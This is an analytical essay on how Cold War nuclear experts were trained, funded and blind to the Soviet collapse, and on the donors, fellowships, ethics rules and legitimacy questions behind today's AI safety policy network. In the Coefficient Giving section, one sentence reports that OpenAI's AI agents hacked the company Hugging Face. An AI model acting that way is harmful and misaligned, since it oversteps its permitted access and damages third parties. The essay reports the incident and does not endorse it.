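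The strangest exception is a 1985 Geneva conference on "Post-Soviet Russia". Its organiser, the Professors World Peace Academy, had ties to the Unification Church, often called the Moonies. Singer and several colleagues declined to attend because of the sponsor and the many ardent cold warriors taking part. When he read the conference's four volumes, he found them serious and responsible, and decided he owed the organisers an apology. He had missed one of the few early discussions of the Soviet collapse because he judged the work by who paid for it.

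### Money, training or secrecy?

Singer thought incentives explained much of the failure. A strategist who accepted the usual assumptions could get a security clearance, consulting fees, summer pay and support for graduate students. A clearance also helped in arguments, because its holder could hint that anyone who had seen the secret evidence would agree. Singer listed foundations among the institutions whose outlook the Soviet specialists shared, but most of the rewards he described for strategists came from the government.

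The foundations' record makes it hard to put most of the blame on them. Carnegie had been paying since 1983 to train Soviet specialists and bring Americans and Russians together. In 1986 some of the scientists in this network set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan, which made sense only if Gorbachev might be serious. Tetlock's liberals and conservatives would also have favoured different donors, and both groups failed to predict the outcome.

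Training probably mattered more. In his review *Security Studies and the End of the Cold War*, Baldwin complains that the field had come to treat security as mainly a question of military force. A scholar trained this way could know a lot about how many missiles would survive an attack but little about whether Soviet citizens still believed in their government. But Singer noticed that the strategists had started out as physicists, economists, biologists, mathematicians and engineers, and still ended up with much the same premises. Hiring from more disciplines hadn't produced more varied opinions about the Soviet Union.

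The critics' own disciplines might not have noticed what the experts missed either. In *Re-Imagining Russian Nuclear Weapons Scientists*, Gusterson wrote that his fellow anthropologists had "almost entirely ignored the cold war" in their theories of global society.

Secrecy explains some of the experts' mistakes much better than others. Americans overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles partly because the real figures were in closed files, but the empty shops and failing farms were not secret. Access to classified material also didn't seem to help people forecast politics. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* reports that the experts in Tetlock's research who had such access did no better than the rest.

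It is also uncertain how much harm this forecasting failure did. Singer believed that it prolonged the arms race by at least five years and deprived Soviet reformers of Western support when they needed it, but this assumes governments would have acted on a better forecast. On the other hand, when the Soviet state began to break up in 1991, Ashton Carter's team at Harvard had a study of the nuclear danger almost ready. Their centre had helped train people to manage a rivalry that was assumed to be permanent, and it adapted within months of the rivalry's end.

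### Learning the strategists' language

Carol Cohn thought the way experts talked also limited what they could think about. In the summer of 1984 she joined a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons and arms control for 48 college teachers, ten of them women. She then spent a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control, where she attended lectures, talked with defence analysts and interviewed graduate students in training. She described the experience in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn 1987).

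She had expected to find the men at the centre callous, but she liked many of them, and was bothered by the question "How can they think this way?" Much of her answer concerned their vocabulary, which she called "technostrategic". Strategists called dead civilians "collateral damage" and an attack on cities a "countervalue" strike. The language was also full of sexual and domestic images, which made the weapons seem exciting or harmless. She thought the language both reflected and helped to shape American nuclear strategy.

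When Cohn used ordinary English, the experts treated her as ignorant or naive. So she learned the jargon and found that she enjoyed it, because it was quick and clever and made her feel like an insider. But she could no longer say what she had wanted to say. The jargon had no word for peace, for example, and the closest term was "strategic stability", which described a relation between weapons. Cohn also noticed that the more she talked this way, the less nuclear war frightened her.

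One of Cohn's examples is close to Schelling's arithmetic about missiles. A strategist explained that if an attacker had to use more warheads than it destroyed, "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". This calculation counted only weapons. As Cohn pointed out, the attacker would have fewer warheads left but be untouched, while about a thousand nuclear explosions would have devastated the other country.

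The usual reply to this criticism is that technical work needs technical language, which is true but only a partial answer. To judge whether a government would be tempted to strike first, an analyst has to count surviving warheads and needs short, exact names for them. Because both sides had defined accuracy in comparable ways, Pavel Podvig could compare their figures and show that American estimates of Soviet missiles were wrong. The physicists who attacked Reagan's missile defence program used the Pentagon's own terms.

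But the reply doesn't justify all of the vocabulary. "Collateral damage" is no more precise than "civilian deaths", so a strategist would lose nothing by using the plainer phrase. Strategists can also use warhead counts to judge the temptation to attack, but not to judge who would be worse off. The strategist in Cohn's example used the right measure for the first question but described it as if it settled both.

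Cohn's claim that the language made some questions impossible to ask is too strong. Randall Forsberg knew the language well, and she gave a talk at Harvard called "Is Disarmament Feasible?" several years before Cohn's workshop. Cohn could answer that Forsberg had to leave Harvard's program to find many people who would listen. In that case, the problem would be one of status and employment as much as vocabulary, and donors would have contributed to it by steering researchers away from disarmament.

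Cohn was the only observer, she was already alarmed by what she heard, and she did most of her research at one site. She might have become less frightened partly because she learned that some of her fears were mistaken. Still, the account has lasted. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute on global conflict, revisited the paper as one of the influential ideas from its past. The institute had hosted the 1987 conference in Ireland where Cohn presented a version. Musgrave points out in his teaching notes, *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, that the paper is now closer in time to the world of Schelling and Herman Kahn than to the present.

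The same institute also published an outsider, the sociologist Todd Gitlin, who asked early what would follow the Cold War. In *Coming Detractions* (1989), a paper for an August 1988 conference, he found it "astounding" that anyone could even ask. He was already worrying about how the American right would mobilise against better relations with Moscow.

### Who was missing from the field

About a fifth of the teachers, 10 of 48, were women, and the people in charge were less varied. The four consultants who advised Ford in 1973 were all men, as were Doty and both of his deputies at Harvard. Ford's university centres outside the United States were in Switzerland, Britain and Australia, with none in Asia, Africa or Latin America. In 1987 Catherine Kelleher founded Women in International Security to help women enter and advance in the profession.

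The MacArthur Foundation took up the field's lack of diversity late, in the final grants it made as it left. Its evaluation found that a more diverse set of organisations and scholars was working on deterrence by the end, but that efforts to increase diversity were also facing a backlash in the field.

It is much harder to show that a different mix of people would have reached different conclusions. Cohn's experience is a reason for doubt, because she arrived as a sceptical woman and the training changed how she thought within a year. Singer called the strategists a fraternity "and sadly, sorority" when he complained about their shared assumptions. If newcomers need existing experts' approval to get fellowships and jobs, those who stay may come to think much like them.

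There is better evidence for people who had a different stake in nuclear weapons, not just a different background. Residents near American weapons sites drew attention to polluted groundwater that strategists had mostly ignored. In Kazakhstan, the American seismologists had wanted to prove that a test ban could be verified, while people who lived near the test site wanted the explosions to stop because they feared for their health. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov started a mass movement there in 1989, and Kazakhstan closed the site two years later. Neither group of residents needed a theory of stability or depended on strategists for a career.

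The field could also have learned more from events outside the superpowers' rivalry. In 1993, South Africa announced that it had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. In *How dawn turned into dusk*, Pelopidas, Taha and Vaughan use sources in several languages to study how experts and officials decided what was possible after the Cold War. They argue that people took Iraq's secret weapons program as a warning about the future, but treated South Africa as a success in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, with little to teach about disarmament.

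South Africa's decision to disarm offers little guidance to Washington or Moscow, because it had only a few bombs and no nuclear-armed enemy. The inspections that followed are more relevant. Outsiders had to check whether a country that had made bombs in secret had really given up all of them. This gave experts a real case for studying the problem of a few hidden weapons, which Schelling had thought would be one of the main dangers in a disarmed world.

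## Who trains and pays AI safety policy experts?

Most organisations that train AI safety policy experts are less than ten years old. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Oxford University in 2018 and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Georgetown University opened its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government, was founded in 2022.

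Some people have worked at more than one of these institutions. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, left for the White House in 2021 and became president of RAND the next year. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND, once the employer of many nuclear strategists, more than $15 million for work on AI and biological risks. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded and now co-directs Horizon, was previously a researcher at CSET. Not everyone at these institutions works on severe risks, though. Much of CSET's research is about China, computer chips and the supply of technical workers.

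### From an evening course to a Senate office

BlueDot Impact started training people in AI safety in 2022. A software engineer who wants to work on AI policy but knows no one in Congress could begin with one of its online courses while keeping her job.

She then needs some work to show an employer. GovAI's fellowships would give her three months on a supervised research project, and GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* explains that they are open to established professionals who are new to the subject. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a Washington version that ran from June to August. The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded after the Second World War, now has AI policy fellows too. Their subjects include how to evaluate the most advanced AI models for government use, according to the Federation's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public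 Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026).

People who can't afford to quit their jobs can apply to Horizon's Career Accelerator, a part-time online program that runs from September to May. The La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) mentions financial support for mid-career professionals who need 3 to 12 months to move into AI policy.

The Horizon Fellowship would get her into a public office. According to Horizon's announcement for 2027, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), she had to apply by 30 August 2026 and then complete interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. From January to March 2027, the new fellows train part-time and online in how the federal government works and how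 to write a policy memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field.

In April and May she looks for a host office. Horizon introduces her to offices and helps her prepare for interviews, but she chooses where to apply and the offices choose whom to accept. She probably starts in the summer. Horizon pays her $130,000 for the year, plus $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving. The host directs all her work and can ask to keep her for a second year.

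Her first year therefore costs Horizon about $153,000, not counting its own staff. An office that wants a software engineer but can't afford one can get her free. That probably helps explain why nearly every fellow finds a host, by Horizon's count. Past hosts include the State Department, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Younger applicants can become junior fellows, who earn $78,000 a year, serve for six months and can work only at think tanks. In its 2027 round, Horizon is also adding senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years' experience, earn $190,000 or more, and may advise senior officials.

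Horizon has more than 100 fellows and alumni, and reports that over 90 per cent of the alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs when their fellowships ended. But Horizon selects people who already want such careers, and some would have found policy jobs in Washington without it. The figure also includes jobs at think tanks, some of which depend on the same donors as Horizon.

Europe has a smaller version of this system. GovAI recruits for its British program much as it does for Washington. The Talos Fellowship prepares people for policy work in Brussels with an online course and, for some, a paid think tank placement.

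### How a charity can pay someone who works for a senator

Congress generally prohibits private subsidies for its own work. In 1977 a House committee reasoned that lending a member of Congress a worker is no different from giving the member money, so the ban covers both. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a member may still accept a fellow paid by an outside organisation if the program mainly benefits the fellow's education rather than the office and doesn't give special interests an undue advantage.

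In one of the manual's examples, a scientist spends a year with the House Science Committee while her employer, a drug company, keeps paying her. The committee may accept her help as long as she doesn't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. By the same reasoning, a Horizon fellow could help draft rules for testing AI models, but not a bill that would give public money to Horizon.

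The Senate has a similar exception, and the supervising senator decides whether a program is mainly educational. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellow whose funding comes mainly from one company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests. If the fellowship lasts more than four weeks, the senator must also publicly report who is paying the fellow and how much, at the start, every quarter, and at the end. A fellow who stays more than 60 days and earns above a threshold ($150,160 in 2025) must file a personal financial disclosure. Horizon's senior fellows would be over that threshold on salary alone, while its ordinary fellows would be under it.

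A lot depends on what counts as an "interest". A charity that sells nothing has few interests if the word means only things the funder could profit from, and its fellows can then work on almost anything. If it means any subject the funder cares about, Horizon's fellows could hardly work on AI in the Senate at all, and journalists have attacked the program on roughly those grounds. Other sponsors face the same question. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that wants stronger safeguards, notes that universities, scientific organisations, think tanks and industry groups all place fellows in Congress. A scientific society presumably cares about research budgets, and its fellows may well end up working on them.

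Federal agencies need a different arrangement, because the law generally forbids officials from taking an outside salary for their government work. One lawful route is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets an agency borrow an employee from a university, a state government or a nonprofit that the agency has certified as eligible. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, says the agency and the employer negotiate who pays, so the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it for two more.

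These rules don't suit a program for career changers very well. The employee must already have spent at least 90 days in a career position at the lending organisation, and the guidance warns agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent jobs or use the Act to help people change careers. An engineer who has just joined a fellowship to move into government might not qualify. Agencies also have other ways to bring in outsiders, and a fellow who goes to a think tank doesn't need the Act, since one nonprofit is paying for somebody to work at another.

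### Coefficient Giving

Much of the money for this system comes from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who started a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011. Its partnership with GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The organisation still gets most of its money from the couple but now wants to work with more donors. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* puts the organisation's grants across all causes since 2014 at more than $4 billion.

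Coefficient Giving is legally a company that recommends grants, not a private foundation. Good Ventures, which is a foundation, makes many of the payments, so those grants appear on Good Ventures' tax forms.

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown fast. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives totals for technical safety research, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It gives two main reasons for the hurry. Its staff think AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors, and want organisations to be large enough to use the money when it comes.

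The largest of these grants went to Resolution, a research group led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving that works on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In July 2026 it announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well the group hires and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026) reports that the group was only a month old and that the grant was about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit. The grant is also more than three times what all private donors together gave each year around 2022 for work on nuclear weapons issues.

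Resolution does technical research and doesn't draft laws, but officials rely on technical groups for evidence, so grants to these groups affect policy indirectly. Coefficient Giving is also giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving has also hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, to lead its policy work there.

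Few people make these decisions. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Grantmakers can back a good idea quickly, but an applicant they turn down has few other people to ask. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. In September 2026 it also put out a call for founders to start organisations it thinks should exist (Coefficient Giving, *Project Tailwind*, 2026). The same donor may therefore pay an expert's salary and be the reason her employer exists.

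### How much comes from the largest donor?

The best public estimate covers all AI safety work, not policy alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest for people seeking grants, collected these figures in the summer of 2026:

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
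| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

If the total includes a few smaller funds, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 per cent of the money in 2025 and will probably supply about 55 per cent in 2026. Its grants have more than doubled, but its share is falling because the OpenAI Foundation has started giving and Longview expects to give nearly six times as much as before.

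These percentages are rough because many of the figures are guesses based on public statements, and the digest counts some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and BlueDot then makes grants. The $400 million is higher than the $351 million Coefficient Giving reports, perhaps because the two figures include different programs. The digest also leaves out some donors who care a lot about policy.

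The share of the total that goes to policy is harder to work out because Coefficient Giving doesn't report it separately. Horizon's tax records show how wide the uncertainty is. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles official filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. About 40 per cent of this came from Good Ventures, which gave $11.8 million, and a related organisation, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which gave $100,000.

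Most of the rest, $17.4 million, came through three large charities that manage donor-advised funds. A donor puts money into an account at the charity, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends grants from it. The donor's name doesn't appear on the charity's tax form. Moskovitz and Tuna's share of Horizon's money would be about 97 per cent if they were behind all three of these grants, and 40 per cent if they were behind none. The forms also contain little information about what the grants were for. One charity recorded its $7.5 million for Horizon, which trains people for technology policy jobs, under "health".

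A reasonable guess is that Coefficient Giving supplies between half and three-quarters of the charitable money for AI safety policy in the United States. The guess is based mostly on its share of all AI safety funding, and better records could easily move it by 10 or 20 percentage points in either direction. It is much more certain that no other donor gives nearly as much.

### Donors with other views

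Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the most important of the donors who want to restrict AI. His Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 grants in 2025. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, his priorities include liability laws, certification of data centres, speed limits on development and off switches for AI systems. An expert who thinks companies should stop building more powerful models might get a more sympathetic hearing from him than from a donor who mainly wants the models tested.

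Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper, so it can pay for advocacy without funding from Coefficient Giving. The digest's list of funders doesn't include the institute, which is one reason to suspect that Coefficient Giving provides a smaller share of policy money than of AI safety money in general.

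Several donors often support the same group, but the number of donors can overstate the number of independent funding sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn's fund and CSET among the research group's backers, and CSET itself started with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

The older foundations have mostly taken up AI for reasons other than catastrophic risk. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI. It covers work, education, culture and democracy as well as security, so probably only a small part of the money will go to people working on catastrophic risks. The Packard Foundation, another member, gave Horizon $75,000 in 2024.

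Horizon accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory of funding for nonprofits. Other programs take both. Britain's AI Security Institute started a grant program called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and it has since grown to £27 million and made its first 60 awards. The institute lists Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the backers, along with the Canadian government's AI safety institute and Schmidt Sciences. A researcher with one of these grants may be looking for faults in models that one of the program's funders sells. This is stakeholder funding, although the companies share the cost with governments and charities and don't own the program.

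### Anthropic's shares

The wealth of AI companies' founders and staff may soon matter more than the companies' own grants. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

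Many employees have promised to give as well, and Anthropic will match some of their gifts at up to three to one. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch of $80 billion for the fund, $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matching gifts.

Very little of this has reached a charity yet. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the founders can change their minds, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The fund's value also depends on the share price, since it is due to receive about 847 million shares. The shares sold for $83 in the offering and closed at $97.17 on the first day. They fell 13 per cent on the second, which would have cut the fund's value by more than $10 billion.

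In September, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, had projected that AI fortunes would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this projection came from a model and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had reached a similar figure in May, at least $37 billion a year.

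Both figures cover every kind of charity, and much of the money may go to global health, animal welfare or universities. But AI safety policy is a small enough field that a tiny share of the money would transform it. One per cent of $40 billion is $400 million a year, which is what Coefficient Giving spent on all AI safety work in 2025, according to the digest.

This money would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna and more dependent on the price of AI companies' shares. A think tank that depends on gifts of Anthropic stock would lose future income if it recommended a rule that would delay the company's next model and investors expected the rule to hurt profits. Donors could weaken the connection by selling the shares early and reinvesting elsewhere, and those who joined Anthropic because they worried about AI may well want strict rules. Even so, the experts' salaries would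 have come from the company they are judging. To some extent they already do, since Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation has an even more direct connection, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its work on AI risks.

### Election money

Some of the same people also spent money on the 2026 elections, and that spending is easy to confuse with grants. The law bars charities from supporting or opposing candidates, so neither Good Ventures nor Horizon could pay for an advertisement urging people to vote for a senator who favours AI regulation. An Anthropic employee who wants to help elect that senator has to sell some shares, pay the tax and give from what is left. If she were giving to a charity, she could donate the shares themselves and take a deduction.

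Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, started Public First, the main pro-safety group, in late 2025 and hoped to raise $50 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the group's political nonprofit, Public First Action, which is linked to committees that support candidates in each party. A rival committee, Leading the Future, opposes state-by-state regulation of AI. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

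None of this belongs in the totals for training and research. Anthropic's $20 million went toward winning elections, though it could have paid for about 130 first-year Horizon fellows. Political committees must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but political nonprofits usually don't have to. The public knows about Anthropic's gift because the company announced it.

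## How legitimate is the AI safety policy network, and what might it miss?

A Horizon fellow can lawfully spend a year advising a senator on AI while a donor pays her salary. Voters, who didn't choose the donor, may still wonder why they should accept the fellow's influence on the law. They would be questioning its legitimacy, meaning the grounds on which people outside a group should accept its influence on public decisions.

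A policy group's influence can be legitimate on three main grounds. The public or its elected representatives may have consented to the group's role. The group may have gained its influence through a fair and open process that gave people with other views a similar chance. Its advice may also produce good results. A group can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Suppose a donor secretly paid an adviser who persuaded Congress to require a safety test, and the test later kept a dangerous model off the market. The result would be good, but the process would be unfair, and Congress would have consented without knowing who was paying the adviser.

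Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, has argued both for and against donors' influence. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he called big philanthropy "a plutocratic element in democratic society". He objected that rich people decide what the public needs, fund it on their own terms and disclose little, through foundations that can by default last forever. Reich would replace the tax deduction for gifts with a flat credit, but he thinks the richest donors would have enormous power even without a tax break. DeVaan, who has studied the donations of the ultra-rich, made a similar objection to AI companies' charity. She told Fortune (2026) that because "the fox can't guard the henhouse", the public should define the companies' altruistic mandate.

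Rob Reich defends foundations with two arguments, both quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013). The pluralism argument is that foundations pay for public goods that government orthodoxy would leave out. The discovery argument is that they can take long-term risks that companies and elected officials usually won't. In a later article, *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, Reich rested his defence on the discovery argument.

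AI safety is a good example of discovery, since Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was already funding work on AI risk in 2017, when the issue was unlikely to decide any Senate race. It is a worse example of pluralism, because one donor probably supplies more than half the charitable money for AI safety policy. An expert who disagrees with that donor's staff has few other funders to turn to.

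*Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply to Reich in Boston Review, concedes only that the two benefits may somewhat reduce the harm that plutocratic institutions do in a democracy. Another reply there, *Money, Power, and Constraint*, objects instead that calling foundations unaccountable takes too formal a view of accountability. Nobody votes for federal judges either, yet informal pressures keep the Supreme Court roughly in line with public opinion. Moskovitz and Tuna also face informal pressure, mostly from journalists. But that pressure works only if journalists find out what the couple are funding, and the couple's money now pays some of those journalists.

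The discovery argument also applies better to some grants than to others. Congress can ignore the findings of donor-funded research on AI risk, but a donor who pays someone helping to write a bill is much closer to the decision.

### Fellows in the Senate

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was then relying on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence before developing advanced AI. Others worked in the Defense Department, the State Department and the House Science Committee. At least two attended a Senate meeting with technology executives that was closed to the press.

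Politico documented these placements well, from Horizon's website, other documents, interviews and photographs. It also suggested that the network was turning Congress toward distant catastrophes and away from present harms, which might suit OpenAI and Anthropic. It based this suggestion mainly on the views of critics such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who worried that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. It did not identify any provision that a fellow had added to or removed from a bill. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide said the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act.

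Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, or direct fellows to particular offices. The claim about screening is harder to accept for the first group of fellows, because a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the program would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The same document said the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, and the sentence about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page.

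Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He told Politico that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". This goes too far, since Open Philanthropy doesn't build AI, but it did have close ties to Anthropic, which does. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

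Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it was misguided to think that money motivated the organisation, its funders or its grantees. He also said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Under that promise he would not profit personally, but his charities would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

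David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure instead of a ban. He imagined the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a separate foundation to supply congressional offices with foreign policy experts. His comparison is more useful than Stretton's because it applies even when nobody makes money. A donor with strong convictions can also have a policy interest that voters would want to know about.

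Horizon does fairly well on consent, because elected members choose whether to accept a fellow, direct her work and answer for their votes. It does less well on fair process, because a free adviser is an advantage most groups can't match. An organisation worried about biased hiring software, for example, may have no donor willing to spend about $150,000 on a fellow. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that others fund technology fellows too, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Zwetsloot also said that offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, and that he hoped programs like his would become unnecessary.

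The think tanks gave similar assurances. Georgetown's CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, although Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its conclusions. It had also reviewed the seat its president, Jason Matheny, held on the trust that helps govern Anthropic, and called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

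One episode at RAND is harder to defend. In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on advanced AI, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not final. Policy drafts often circulate privately, but congressional staff already had this one while its likely critics could not read it.

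### Would licences have protected the big companies?

Raji thought only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would strengthen their monopoly. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would instead burden OpenAI and Anthropic and leave smaller companies alone.

They may both be right, about different stages of a company's growth. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year. A company that spends billions on computing would barely notice, but a start-up with $10 million could not pay. If only the most powerful models need a licence, the start-up owes nothing, as Levine said. But it would owe the full cost as soon as it tried to build a model to compete with the leaders. Whether the rule protects the leaders depends on where the law sets the threshold and how quickly the regulator decides.

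The companies disagreed about licences. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to require them, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said in June 2023 that he opposed them because they looked like "picking winners". If the network was promoting licences to help Anthropic, it was doing so despite opposition from at least one of the company's founders.

The charge came back in 2025, when David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted rules that would favour it over competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the claim (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

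### A fellow and a chip bill

The Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* discussed export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. The newspaper found two profiles on Horizon's own website describing fellows' work on these controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both fellows then received offers to stay in government.

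The Examiner also reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow, and that he introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. This order of events shows only that the fellow had an opportunity to do so. National security hawks had wanted tighter controls for their own reasons, and a senator who already agreed with them might have chosen a fellow who could help.

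Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions and that the host decides what a fellow works on. Some of the newspaper's findings support this. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited fellows. Some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI or against heavy regulation. The article also repeated Stretton's 2023 objection, but that repetition does not count as a second finding by his group.

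American AI companies could gain from rules that put them ahead of foreign buyers for scarce chips. In a statement about its donation to Public First Action, Anthropic supported tighter export controls and presented them as a matter of national security. The company may sincerely believe the security argument and also profit from the controls, and no one can tell from the policy alone how much each motivates its support.

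### Who pays the reporters?

Some of the same donors fund journalism about AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains fellows for three months and then places them in newsrooms for nine, according to its *Fellowship*. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million in funding from 11 donors. Coefficient Giving supplied 89 per cent of it and Jaan Tallinn 8 per cent.

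In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the articles that year's fellows wrote and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It concluded that donors were paying for stories that amplified their own concerns. But it did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who presumably also often write about regulation.

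The Examiner's own list of stories weakens the charge, because most of them concern present harms of the kind that Politico's sources accused the same donors of pushing aside. The stories cover deepfakes, cheating, prejudice in AI models, the energy use of data centres, and chatbots that might encourage self-harm.

The newspaper had a better point about staffing. NBC News took on a Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. When newsrooms are cutting jobs, a donor who pays for a reporter can increase coverage of a subject without editing any article.

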